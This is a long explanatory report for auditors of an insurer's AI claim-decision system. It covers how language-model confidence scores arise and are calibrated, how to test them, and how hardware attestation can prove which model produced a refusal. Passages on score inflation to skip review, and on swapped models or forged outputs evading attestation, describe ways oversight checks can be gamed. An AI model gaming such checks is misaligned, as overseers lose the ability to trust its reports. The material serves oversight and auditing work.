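However, probes may fail on unfamiliar material. The probe that Farquhar and colleagues trained did worse on sets of questions that differed from its training data. A probe that an insurer trained on car accidents may not work for burst pipes. Repeated errors are a problem for probes too. In Tan and colleagues' main test on Llama 3.1 8B, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.79 on repeated ones. Adding a probe on a second model that had read the same answer raised the AUROC on repeated errors to 0.87. This probably helps because models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B repeated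 an error every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

### How a stated number arises

If the activations contain useful information about correctness, it is odd that the stated number reflects so little of it. Two studies from 2026 examined the internals of models to find out where the number comes from.

Kumaran and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied whether a model works out its confidence when the prompt asks for it or earlier, while answering. They used Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion weights. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, then a request for a confidence rating.

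In one experiment on Gemma, researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence case. The stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Copying activations from the next position had no such effect. In another experiment, they blocked the model from drawing on the question and answer while it produced the rating. This affected the rating no more than a control did. Blocking access to the line break instead changed the rating in about 21% of cases.

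The model appears to form its confidence while answering, store it just after the answer, and read it out later. The interventions had only partial effects, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this as the main route but not the only one. They also found that token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, so the stated number is not just the token probability put into words, and an auditor can't substitute one for the other.

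In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen's base version (the model before instruction training), the accuracy probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the actual share of right answers.

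A probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and the cosine of the angle between two directions measures how similar they are, from 1 (identical) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). The cosine between Qwen's accuracy direction and its stated-confidence direction was below 0.04 at every layer, so shifting the activations along the accuracy direction raises the accuracy estimate but barely changes the estimate of stated confidence. Comparing one direction per signal could miss a more complicated connection, so Miao and Ungar also compared ten per signal. The two sets were nearly as far apart as random ones.

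The relationship between the two directions changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar found the directions with a different method, based on the average difference between high and low cases. The cosine reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for confidence and a solution together. They attribute the drop to interference from reasoning, but this explanation is less certain than the measurement because the combined prompt asked for the confidence number before the solution.

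The two studies seem to reach different conclusions about how informative a model's stated confidence is. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B used the whole scale and ranked its answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71. But they asked for confidence after the answer, while Miao and Ungar asked before it and worked only with smaller models. Neither result necessarily applies to the insurer's system, which has its own model and prompt.

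### How training shapes the score

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests will tend to get one that always answers.

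"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it has more than a 90% chance of being right. An insurer could score its system this way, with no penalty for passing doubtful claims to an adjuster.

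Later stages of training can also make good scores worse. A model first learns to predict text, and it is penalized when its probabilities are systematically too high or too low, which tends to make them well calibrated. Developers then train it on people's preferences between answers and on other rewards, which may not penalize overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

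Ding suggests, but didn't test, that preference training may also raise agreement by concentrating the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. Miao and Ungar observed that instruction-tuned models were more overconfident than their base versions, but those models had been through several kinds of training, so preference training may not be the whole cause.

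Researchers have tried to train overconfidence away. Damani and colleagues introduced a method called RLCR in 2025, which gives each answer the reward *z* − (*c* − *z*)². Here *c* is the stated confidence, and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 20% earns −0.04. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*², which is smallest when *c* equals *p*. So stating the true probability earns the most. (The penalty is known as the Brier score, and auditors also use it to test confidence scores.)

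In practice, a model may never produce the right confidence score during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B stated confidence below 50% in under 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning rewards only what the model produces, so scores it rarely states have little chance of being rewarded. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

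Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before the reinforcement learning that trains the model on examples across the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each example is halfway between the share of 50 attempts that were right and the result of that attempt, counted as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, a right attempt gets a target of 70% and a wrong one gets 20%.

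This extra stage improved calibration for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested. For RLCR, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on general questions fell from 31 to 18 percentage points, which is still a large error for an insurer. Without reinforcement learning, the extra stage narrowed the gap on general questions but made the scores worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

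Cacioli's attempt on Gemma 3 4B shows how easily such training can fail. He ran each training question ten times and trained the model to state a confidence matching its share of correct answers. His original plan left out questions the model usually got wrong, so almost all the remaining examples had a target of 95%. The model learned to write 95%, and AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When he put the difficult questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%. Answers it marked 5% were correct 22% of the time, and answers it marked 95% were correct 77% of the time. It also answered 7.5 percentage points fewer trivia questions correctly than before training. This second attempt wasn't part of his preregistered plan, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

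### What to ask the operator for

The auditor should ask the insurer for the following, as they stood on the day of the refusal:

- the method and formula that produced the score
- the full prompt, including the scale and whether the model gives its number before or after the answer
- the model version, the temperature and whether reasoning was on
- for agreement, the number of runs and the rule for grouping answers
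- for a probe, the cases that the operator trained it on
- the raw score, every later adjustment, and the data behind each adjustment

Asking for confidence in the prompt can change a model's answers. When Cacioli replaced the percentage with a choice of ten verbal categories, five of his seven small models fell below 5% accuracy, though most of them had been right on well over half the questions. If the insurer added a request for confidence after measuring its system's accuracy, that figure may no longer apply.

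Adjustments can change a score a lot. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each possible answer and rescaled the numbers when they didn't add up to 100%. If the insurer's model gave 97% to "not covered" and 40% to "covered", the same rescaling would turn 97% into 71%.

Another common adjustment compares raw scores with past results. If 82% of earlier decisions with a raw score of 97% were right, the software displays 82%. One method, isotonic regression, ensures that a higher raw score never leads to a lower displayed one. The adjusted score may be much more accurate on average, but it can't distinguish between claims that had the same raw score, and it may be inaccurate for types of claim missing from the past results.

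Operators with access to a model's internals can also change the confidence score before the model writes it. Miao and Ungar used their accuracy probe to set a target score for each question, then altered the model's activations to push its stated confidence towards that target. On maths problems, this cut Mistral 7B's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 35 percentage points to 3. Such a score looks like stated confidence but comes from a probe, so the auditor also needs to ask what cases the probe was trained on.

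Finally, the auditor should ask what happens when the software can't find a score in the model's text. In one of Ding's comparisons, software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of 50 science questions. If the insurer's software drops such cases, the insurer's confidence figures cover only some of its decisions. If the software fills the gap with a default value, the homeowner's 97% may not have come from the model.

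## Testing a confidence score before relying on it

If the model's 97% score is accurate, about 3 in 100 decisions with that score will be wrong, so proving the homeowner's refusal wrong would not discredit the score. To test it, an auditor needs many cases with known answers. The usual measures are the Brier score, expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

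### The three measures on 87 conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, provide an example small enough to work through by hand. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability of success for each one and then tried to prove or disprove them all. The researchers left out eight conjectures that somebody had already settled and five with faulty wording. For the other 87 the mean stated probability was 0.617, so the model should have settled about 54. It settled 9. (All nine solutions have computer-checked proofs, though some of the proofs take certain geometric facts as given.)

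The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the result:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

*N* is the number of cases, *p*ᵢ is the probability stated for case *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The model scored 0.351. Someone who said 0.5 for every conjecture would have scored 0.25, because every squared distance would have been 0.5². Someone who knew the overall success rate, 9/87, and stated it every time would have scored (9/87) × (78/87), or about 0.093. That is far better than the model's score, but giving every conjecture the same number doesn't help anyone decide which to work on. The Brier score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, so a good score doesn't show which of them is good.

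ECE measures calibration alone. The auditor sorts the cases into bands by stated probability, takes the gap between the mean probability and the success rate in each band, and averages the gaps, giving larger bands more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b/*N*) × |mean *p* in band *b* − success rate in band *b*|

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Settled | Gap | Gap × share of conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
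| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (0.048) | 0.477 | 0.230 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (0.053) | 0.568 | 0.124 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (0.176) | 0.548 | 0.107 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (0.375) | 0.450 | 0.041 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 (0.000) | 0.900 | 0.010 |

Before rounding, the last column adds up to 0.513, the figure that Khaitan and colleagues report.

ECE depends on where the bands begin and end. Suppose a model scores half of an insurer's cases at 60% and half at 100%, and 80% of the decisions in each half are right. The ECE is 0.20 if each half has its own band, but 0 if one band covers all the cases, because the mean score and the accuracy are then both 80%. Michael and colleagues point out that ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so they report average confidence minus accuracy as well. The direction matters to the insurer's customers because an overconfident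 model leaves wrong refusals in place, while an underconfident one mostly wastes adjusters' time.

AUROC measures ranking alone. It compares every success with every failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher score + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Pairing each of the nine settled conjectures with each of the 78 unsettled ones gives 702 pairs. The model's AUROC was 0.714, so it gave the settled conjecture the higher probability in about 501 of them, counting ties as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so dividing them all by ten would not change it.

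| Forecast | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.351 | 0.513 | 0.714 |
| 0.5 every time | 0.250 | 0.397 | 0.5 |
| The true rate every time | 0.093 | 0 | 0.5 |

The model's scores are very inaccurate as probabilities, but they may still be useful for choosing problems. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%).

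The evidence that the model was overconfident is much stronger than the evidence that it could rank the problems. Bad luck can't plausibly account for 9 successes when the model's forecasts implied 54. But nine successes are too few to measure AUROC well, and they weren't all independent, since one argument settled two related problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues allowed for such links, on a slightly larger set of 92 conjectures, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance (0.5). They don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem, so it may have put more effort into the ones it rated highly. The model also chose the problems itself and left out any it rated below 50%. It made its forecasts before starting work, whereas the insurer's model gives a score along with a finished decision.

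Larger studies support the same lesson, though. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether texts contained particular kinds of error, across 9,852 items (*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*). All six were overconfident on average. Their confidence still separated right decisions from wrong ones better than chance for every kind of error, although the five cheaper models averaged an AUROC of only 0.67 to 0.73.

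### The same model on different tasks

A vendor may offer the insurer a calibration figure from a public benchmark. For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models the same 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts no model could be expected to know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. (An earlier version with 100 questions and a different scoring rule had the human far ahead of every model, according to Confidence Bench's *A Benchmark for Gauging Overconfidence in LLMs*.)

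Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models scored worse, partly because of how the Brier score works. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time and scored 0.191, slightly worse than the random guesser. If it had stated 67% for every question, it would have scored about 0.22, so its confidence did contain some information. Of the five, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than it would have done by always stating its own accuracy (0.367 against about 0.247). An auditor who receives a Brier score should compare it with the score the model would get by always stating its accuracy, which can be calculated from the accuracy alone.

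Calibration results for models released since then vary, even for the same model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. The model rated its confidence at 90 or higher on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but 82.9% of the answers were right. On the conjectures, the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points.

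Claude Fable 5 did better on the same documents. Of the 97 answers it scored 90 or higher, 95% were right, compared with only 65% of the 20 answers it scored in the 80s. Sánchez's automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format (such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million"), so the models' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

Ibrahim and Zaki's *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) also found newer Claude models fairly well calibrated, with a median ECE over 15 tasks of 0.066 for Opus 5 and 0.073 for Fable 5.1. But Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.157 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.187 for GPT-6 Luna. Across the five cheaper models in their study, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. A benchmark figure is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave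 on water-damage cases, so the insurer has to test it on those cases.

### Choosing a threshold

The insurer probably wants the score for a rule such as "the model decides alone when its score is at least 90%, and an adjuster decides the rest". To choose the number, it needs labelled cases, meaning cases with an independently established answer. Suppose adjusters who haven't seen the model's answers decide 1,000 past water-damage cases, and the comparison looks like this:

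| Lowest score at which the model decides alone | Cases it decides | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 18 | 3.0% |
| 90% | 750 | 36 | 4.8% |
| 80% | 900 | 72 | 8.0% |
| No threshold | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% |

If the insurer tolerates 5% errors, a threshold of 90% may not be strict enough. The error rate in the sample of 750 cases is within that limit, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3% to 6.3%. With a threshold of 95%, the range is about 1.6% to 4.4%. A cautious auditor would insist on 95%, even though adjusters would then have to decide another 150 cases in every thousand.

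Refusals have their own 5% limit, so the insurer should also work out their error rate at each threshold.

After choosing a threshold, the insurer should test it on cases that were not used to choose it, because the threshold that does best on one set of cases does so partly by luck. Liu and colleagues measured this effect for a rule that passed the items with the lowest confidence scores from one model to other models. They used four-fifths of the data to choose how many items to pass on and tested that choice on the remaining fifth. Accuracy was at most 0.52 points lower than when they chose and tested on the same items. But they had at least 1,600 items for each kind of error, and an insurer with 100 labelled cases could see a bigger drop.

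Labelled cases drawn at random from all the decisions are more representative than appeals. Appeals include only refusals that a customer contested, and customers with strong cases are probably more likely to contest. A threshold based on appeals would therefore reflect those customers, not everyone else. However, appeals have already been decided, while a random sample means paying adjusters to decide cases that nobody has complained about.

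### Recalibrating the scores

The insurer can change the scores instead of the threshold. With the conjectures, this could mean replacing each stated probability with the success rate in its band, after merging the top two bands so that the 90% conjecture doesn't end up below the 80% ones. The new probabilities are 5%, 5%, 18% and 33%, and the Brier score drops from 0.351 to 0.084. Always stating the overall success rate already scored 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from lowering the probabilities, and very little comes from ranking. These figures are also optimistic, because they come from the same 87 results used to set the new probabilities.

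Temperature scaling needs fewer labelled cases because it adjusts only one number. It converts each score *p* to its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), divides by a constant *T* that fits the labelled cases best, and converts the result back to a probability. If *T* is 2, a score of 97% becomes 85% and a score of 90% becomes 75%. (The division resembles the one that the sampling temperature performs, but here it happens after the model has answered and doesn't affect the answer.)

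Temperature scaling can't improve ranking because it never changes the order of the scores. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), an adjustment labelled "TS", probably temperature scaling, cut the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions from 0.386 to 0.154, while AUROC stayed at 0.794.

### Conformal methods

A conformal method returns a set of possible answers with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. For the insurer, it could work as follows:

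1. Take 199 labelled cases. For each, record how little probability the model gave to the right decision: 100% minus that probability.
2. Sort these 199 numbers from smallest to largest and take the 180th. Suppose it is 70%.
3. For a new case, keep every decision whose number is 70% or less, which means every decision to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%.

If the model gives "not covered" 97% and "covered" 3%, the set contains only "not covered". If it gives them 62% and 38%, the set contains both, and the case goes to an adjuster.

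The set is guaranteed to contain the right decision at least 90% of the time, averaged over new cases and over possible choices of labelled cases. This holds however badly calibrated the model is, but a model with useless scores produces more sets that contain both decisions.

The proof assumes only that the new case and the labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when all are random draws from the same population. The new case's number is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it takes one of the lowest 180 is 180/200, or 90%.

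A change in the mix of cases breaks this assumption. Suppose 90% of the labelled cases are burst pipes and 10% are storm damage, and the set contains the right decision for 95% of the burst pipe cases but only 45% of the storm damage cases. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. Then a wet autumn makes storm damage half of all cases. The rate falls to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%, and the set misses the right decision in 300 of every 1,000 cases instead of 100.

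The guarantee was already of little use to customers with storm damage, because it covered only the average. The insurer can fix this by choosing a separate cut-off for each type of damage. The guarantee then applies to each type, and a change in the mix no longer invalidates it, provided cases within each type stay the same. But this requires enough labelled cases of every type.

The 90% also applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among cases where the method returns a single decision. Suppose the method returns both decisions in 500 of 1,000 cases, which means the right one is always included in those 500. If the right decision is missing in 100 of the 1,000 cases, all 100 are among the 500 cases with a single decision, and 20% of the decisions that the model makes alone are wrong. An insurer could truthfully advertise a 90% guarantee while one in five of its automatic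 decisions was wrong. The auditor should ask for the error rate among single-decision cases.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that temperature scaling and conformal methods add calibration from outside the model, which has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right. That may be true, but an auditor has no particular reason to care where the calibration comes from, as long as someone keeps testing it.

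### How a score stops working

If the provider replaces the model in June, the insurer's threshold can become wrong even if the new model is better, because the insurer chose it for the old model's scores. In the portrait study, GPT-5.5 was underconfident by 6.8 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol was almost exactly calibrated. An insurer that had learned to treat GPT-5.5's 90% as about 97% would trust the new model too much. A change of settings can have a similar effect. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.117 at standard reasoning effort and 0.141 at low effort. A new version often suddenly changes the distribution of scores, which the auditor can see without any labelled cases. But accuracy can change while the distribution stays the same, so the insurer should label a new sample after every update.

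A shift towards harder cases is more difficult to spot, because confidence tends to change less than accuracy. Michael and colleagues asked models to predict a person's age at death and to state the probability that the guess fell within a given number of years. In the hardest version, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easy science and reading questions, most of the models were underconfident. If a storm brings the insurer unusually complicated cases, average confidence may fall only slightly while accuracy falls a lot. Early signs of such a shift include changes in the types of damage, the amounts at stake and the number of documents per case.

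Confidence scores can be badly miscalibrated for rare types of case without affecting the average much. If 5% of cases have scores 40 points too high and the rest are perfectly calibrated, average confidence is only 2 points above accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki found such a pattern in Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible label. Its median expected calibration error was 0.157, but its error on a task about empathy was 0.538.

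*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English. In African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. An insurer that compared the two methods only on English files would see no reason to prefer either. Reporting results for each type of case would reveal such differences, but small groups produce imprecise estimates. If the model is right in 16 of 20 cases, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

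Scores can also bunch at the top. All 123 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to Sánchez's questions had a score of at least 90, so a threshold of 90 would have let every mistake through. The auditor can spot bunching by plotting the scores, and should then check whether the small remaining differences predict correctness, because sometimes they don't. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the stated confidence of five out of six frontier models either had no connection with correctness or was higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed a lot between models, so the number mainly reflected which model was answering.

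Finally, someone may benefit from high scores. If cases above 90% skip review, the insurer saves an adjuster's time whenever a score rises from 88% to 91%. The insurer can raise scores by rewording the prompt or changing the recalibration formula. Vendors may also benefit, since they have a product to sell. Liu and colleagues note that providers describe their models' probabilities as calibrated scores or as estimates of the true probability, yet all five of the cheaper models the study tested were overconfident. A model may also give inflated scores because its training rewarded them.

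One warning sign is a cluster of scores just above the threshold, say 200 cases at 90–91% and only 12 at 88–89%. The cluster can be innocent, because models often give round numbers. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, 61% of the probabilities from reasoning models and 91% of those from other models were round. The auditor should therefore compare the scores with those from before the threshold existed, and measure accuracy just above it.

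Contracts can also encourage accurate confidence scores. If the insurer pays its vendor according to the Brier score on cases that the auditor picks, the vendor does best when each confidence score matches the model's true chance of being right. Paying for a high average confidence score would reward the vendor for exaggerating.

### What an imperfect score can still do

There is still a good case for collecting confidence scores. They cost almost nothing and can be collected for every decision, whereas the insurer can afford to have adjusters re-examine perhaps a few hundred cases a year. Even a mediocre score can help adjusters choose which cases to check first. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Sol gave 88% of its decisions a confidence of 0.9 or more, and those decisions included 69% of its errors. That is a poor record, but someone who checked only the other 12% of decisions would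 have found 31% of the errors.

Confidence scores can also determine which cases go to other models. Liu and colleagues let the best of the cheaper models decide, but passed the items it was least confident about to one or two others. This combination matched or beat GPT-6 Sol on three of five kinds of error, at 1.2–3.3% of the cost. For contradictions within a text, however, the best policy was to pass on no items.

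Scores can also make an audit more precise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used confidence only to sort answers into groups. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54% of 8,000 exam questions correctly, and they simulated thousands of audits in which someone checks 200 of the answers and estimates the accuracy of the rest. Sampling each confidence band in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.46 percentage points. Checking the same number from every band gave 4.56, because too few of the checks fell in the top band, which held most of the answers. A plain random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence reduces the checking needed by roughly a fifth. This is a modest gain, but the method works even if the scores are badly calibrated.

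The auditor has to weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. Suppose 900 of the insurer's 1,000 decisions have high scores and 100 have low ones. The auditor checks 50 of each and finds 2 errors among the high scores (4%) and 20 among the low scores (40%). The error rate in the sample is 22%, but the best estimate for all 1,000 decisions is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%.

An insurer that sends adjusters only low-scoring decisions can't make this calculation, because nobody checks the high-scoring ones and the insurer stops learning how often they are wrong. It should keep sending adjusters a random sample of high-scoring decisions, including refusals. With a score of 97%, the homeowner's case would have been near the bottom of any review list, so without such a sample only her complaint could have brought it to anyone's attention.

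## Obtaining and checking a hardware attestation

The tests of a confidence score apply only to the model version the insurer tested, so the auditor needs to know whether the insurer used that version to refuse the homeowner's claim in March. The auditor can't rely on the decision log for this, because the insurer's AI team writes it. A hardware attestation is a statement of which software a server loaded. A chip in the server that processed the claim signs the statement with a key that neither the insurer nor the provider should be able to extract.

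### How remote attestation works

The auditor can check a hardware attestation without visiting the server, which is why engineers call the process remote attestation. According to Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the process starts at the factory, where the manufacturer issues a certificate for each device's built-in key pair. The certificate shows that anything signed with the private key comes from a genuine device.

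The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Sokolov's *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) applies them to records of what AI systems did. The *attester*, here the provider's server, produces a signed statement called the *evidence*. The *verifier* checks the evidence against *reference values* (the hashes of the approved software) and *endorsements* (the manufacturer's certificates). The *relying party*, here the auditor, acts on the verifier's result. In a self-report, the operator's own software does all of this.

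For the burst-pipe claim, the procedure would be:

1. As the server starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it, and later a hash of the model file. These hashes are called measurements.
2. Someone outside the insurer and the provider sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number.
3. The model decides the claim. The server's software hashes the output, and the chip signs the measurements, the nonce and the output's hash together. The signed statement is called a quote.
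4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, the nonce against the one sent, and the measurements against the reference values.
5. The auditor hashes the refusal and confirms that the result matches the hash in the quote.

The chip doesn't store a separate hash for every file. It combines them in a small number of registers, using the rule

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

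If the server loads its firmware, then the operating system, then the model, the register's final value depends on all three and on their order. Software can add a measurement to the register but can't set it to a chosen value. A server that has loaded the wrong model would have to restart to clear that model's measurement from the register.

### Four cases on an emulated chip

Sokolov tried the procedure on a record of an AI agent's action. One register held a value that stood for the model, and the quote covered the hash of the action's outcome together with a nonce. He then ran four cases:

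| What Sokolov presented | Equivalent for the insurer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The approved state and a fresh nonce | The declared model refused the claim | Attested |
| A different value in the model's register | A cheaper model refused the claim | Contested: the signature is valid, but the measurement doesn't match |
| An old quote in answer to a new nonce | The insurer reuses a quote from January | Expired |
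| A forged outcome with a genuine quote | Someone rewrites the refusal afterwards | Rejected: the outcome doesn't match the quote |

The swapped model matters most to an auditor because the insurer's log could still contain a properly signed entry for an authorised decision. Only the measurement would show that a different model had been running.

All four cases came out as designed, but Sokolov ran them on one workstation, using software that imitates a security chip. He put an arbitrary value in the register, rather than the hash of a real model, and changed it to simulate a swap. His verifier skipped the check of the manufacturer's certificates. The experiment shows that the steps work together, but Sokolov says it can't support conclusions about real hardware.

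Another gap, which real hardware of this kind would share, is that the chip signs whatever hash the software sends it without observing the model. Suppose the server loads the declared model, but an employee types a refusal by hand and the software submits the hash of that text. The measurements, nonce and hash would all match. To rule this out, the auditor has to know that the measured software submits hashes only of text the model generated, and that nobody can bypass that software.

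Random sampling doesn't weaken the link between the quote and the output. But according to Sokolov, to confirm the output by rerunning the model, the quote would also have to cover the sampling settings and the state of the random number generator, and the rerun would have to do its arithmetic in the same way. A quote doesn't reveal discarded runs, so the auditor still needs a log with no missing entries.

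### Attesting a decision made months ago

An auditor who arrives in November can't send a nonce to the server as it was in March. If nobody collected a quote in March, attestation can show only what the server is running in November.

RFC 9334 allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, nonces, or epoch identifiers. An epoch identifier is a value that changes at intervals and that many machines can share. For example, a regulator could publish a new random number every morning, and every quote from that day would have to include it. The insurer couldn't have prepared a quote before that morning, because it couldn't have guessed the number. But in November it could still load the declared model, look up the number for the day of the refusal, and get a quote that appears to date from March.

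The insurer therefore also has to deposit each quote, or its hash, with an outside party on the day of the decision. The deposit shows that the quote was made no later than that day, and the random number already rules out an earlier date. Some services already keep part of this record. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes providers whose attestations and code changes go into public logs, so an auditor can later look up what ran on a particular day.

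### Attesting the processor and the GPU together

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's operator and can sign a statement of what it loaded. It is meant to stop an administrator from interfering with the software after it loads, which a chip that just records what a server loaded doesn't do. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that TEEs separate the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from whoever controls the data. A cloud company can own the server without being able to read or change what happens inside the TEE.

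Current designs such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can protect an entire virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one. The processor encrypts the memory of this "confidential" virtual machine with keys that the host's operating system never has.

Large language models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to cover them too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how this works on a server with Intel processors. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the machine encrypts traffic between processor and GPU and among GPUs. The verifier receives a TDX quote, which contains the virtual machine's measurements, and a separate report from the GPU. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted connection only after the certificates and signatures pass verification.

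The auditor needs both the processor's quote and the GPU's report. The quote alone doesn't rule out that the approved software is sending its work to an unprotected GPU. The report would show a genuine NVIDIA device, but not which software was using it. The verifier also has to establish that both documents come from the same machine. *OpenPcc* (2026) combines the two documents in an open-source prototype on Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100, and adds tamper-evident logs of the software.

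Even these two documents may not identify the model. The virtual machine's start-up measurement covers the software it boots with, but the weights may load later from a separate disk. Unless that software hashes the weights and adds the hash to the record, the attestation shows only that an approved program loaded some model. Sokolov notes that not all deployments measure the model file. The auditor should therefore first ask whether this deployment does.

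### From the machine to the individual output

Suppose the provider's server started at 9:00 with the right model, and the refusal arrived at 14:10. The attestation from that morning describes the machine, but further evidence is needed to connect it to the refusal.

One way to link outputs to an attestation is to create a signing key inside the TEE. In a press release about its "Sealed Inference" service, 0G describes software that generates a key pair at start-up and never lets the private key leave the TEE. The attestation reports from the processor and GPU include the public key. If the software then signs each output with the private key, the auditor checks the full attestation once and then only has to check an ordinary signature for each decision.

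Phala's *Private Inference* describes a similar service from a smaller provider. Before sending any data, the customer's software requests a quote with a fresh nonce and checks it locally, and it can accept only releases on an approved list. The service then returns signed receipts with its answers. Both descriptions come from companies that sell the service.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) defines a complete certificate for an output as one that would tie the output to its input, the model weights and the configuration of the TEE. If the input were missing, the insurer could attach the refusal of somebody else's flood claim to the homeowner's file. If the weights were missing, the insurer could have used a cheaper model to write the refusal. If the configuration were missing, the auditor wouldn't know whether the software could have altered the text.

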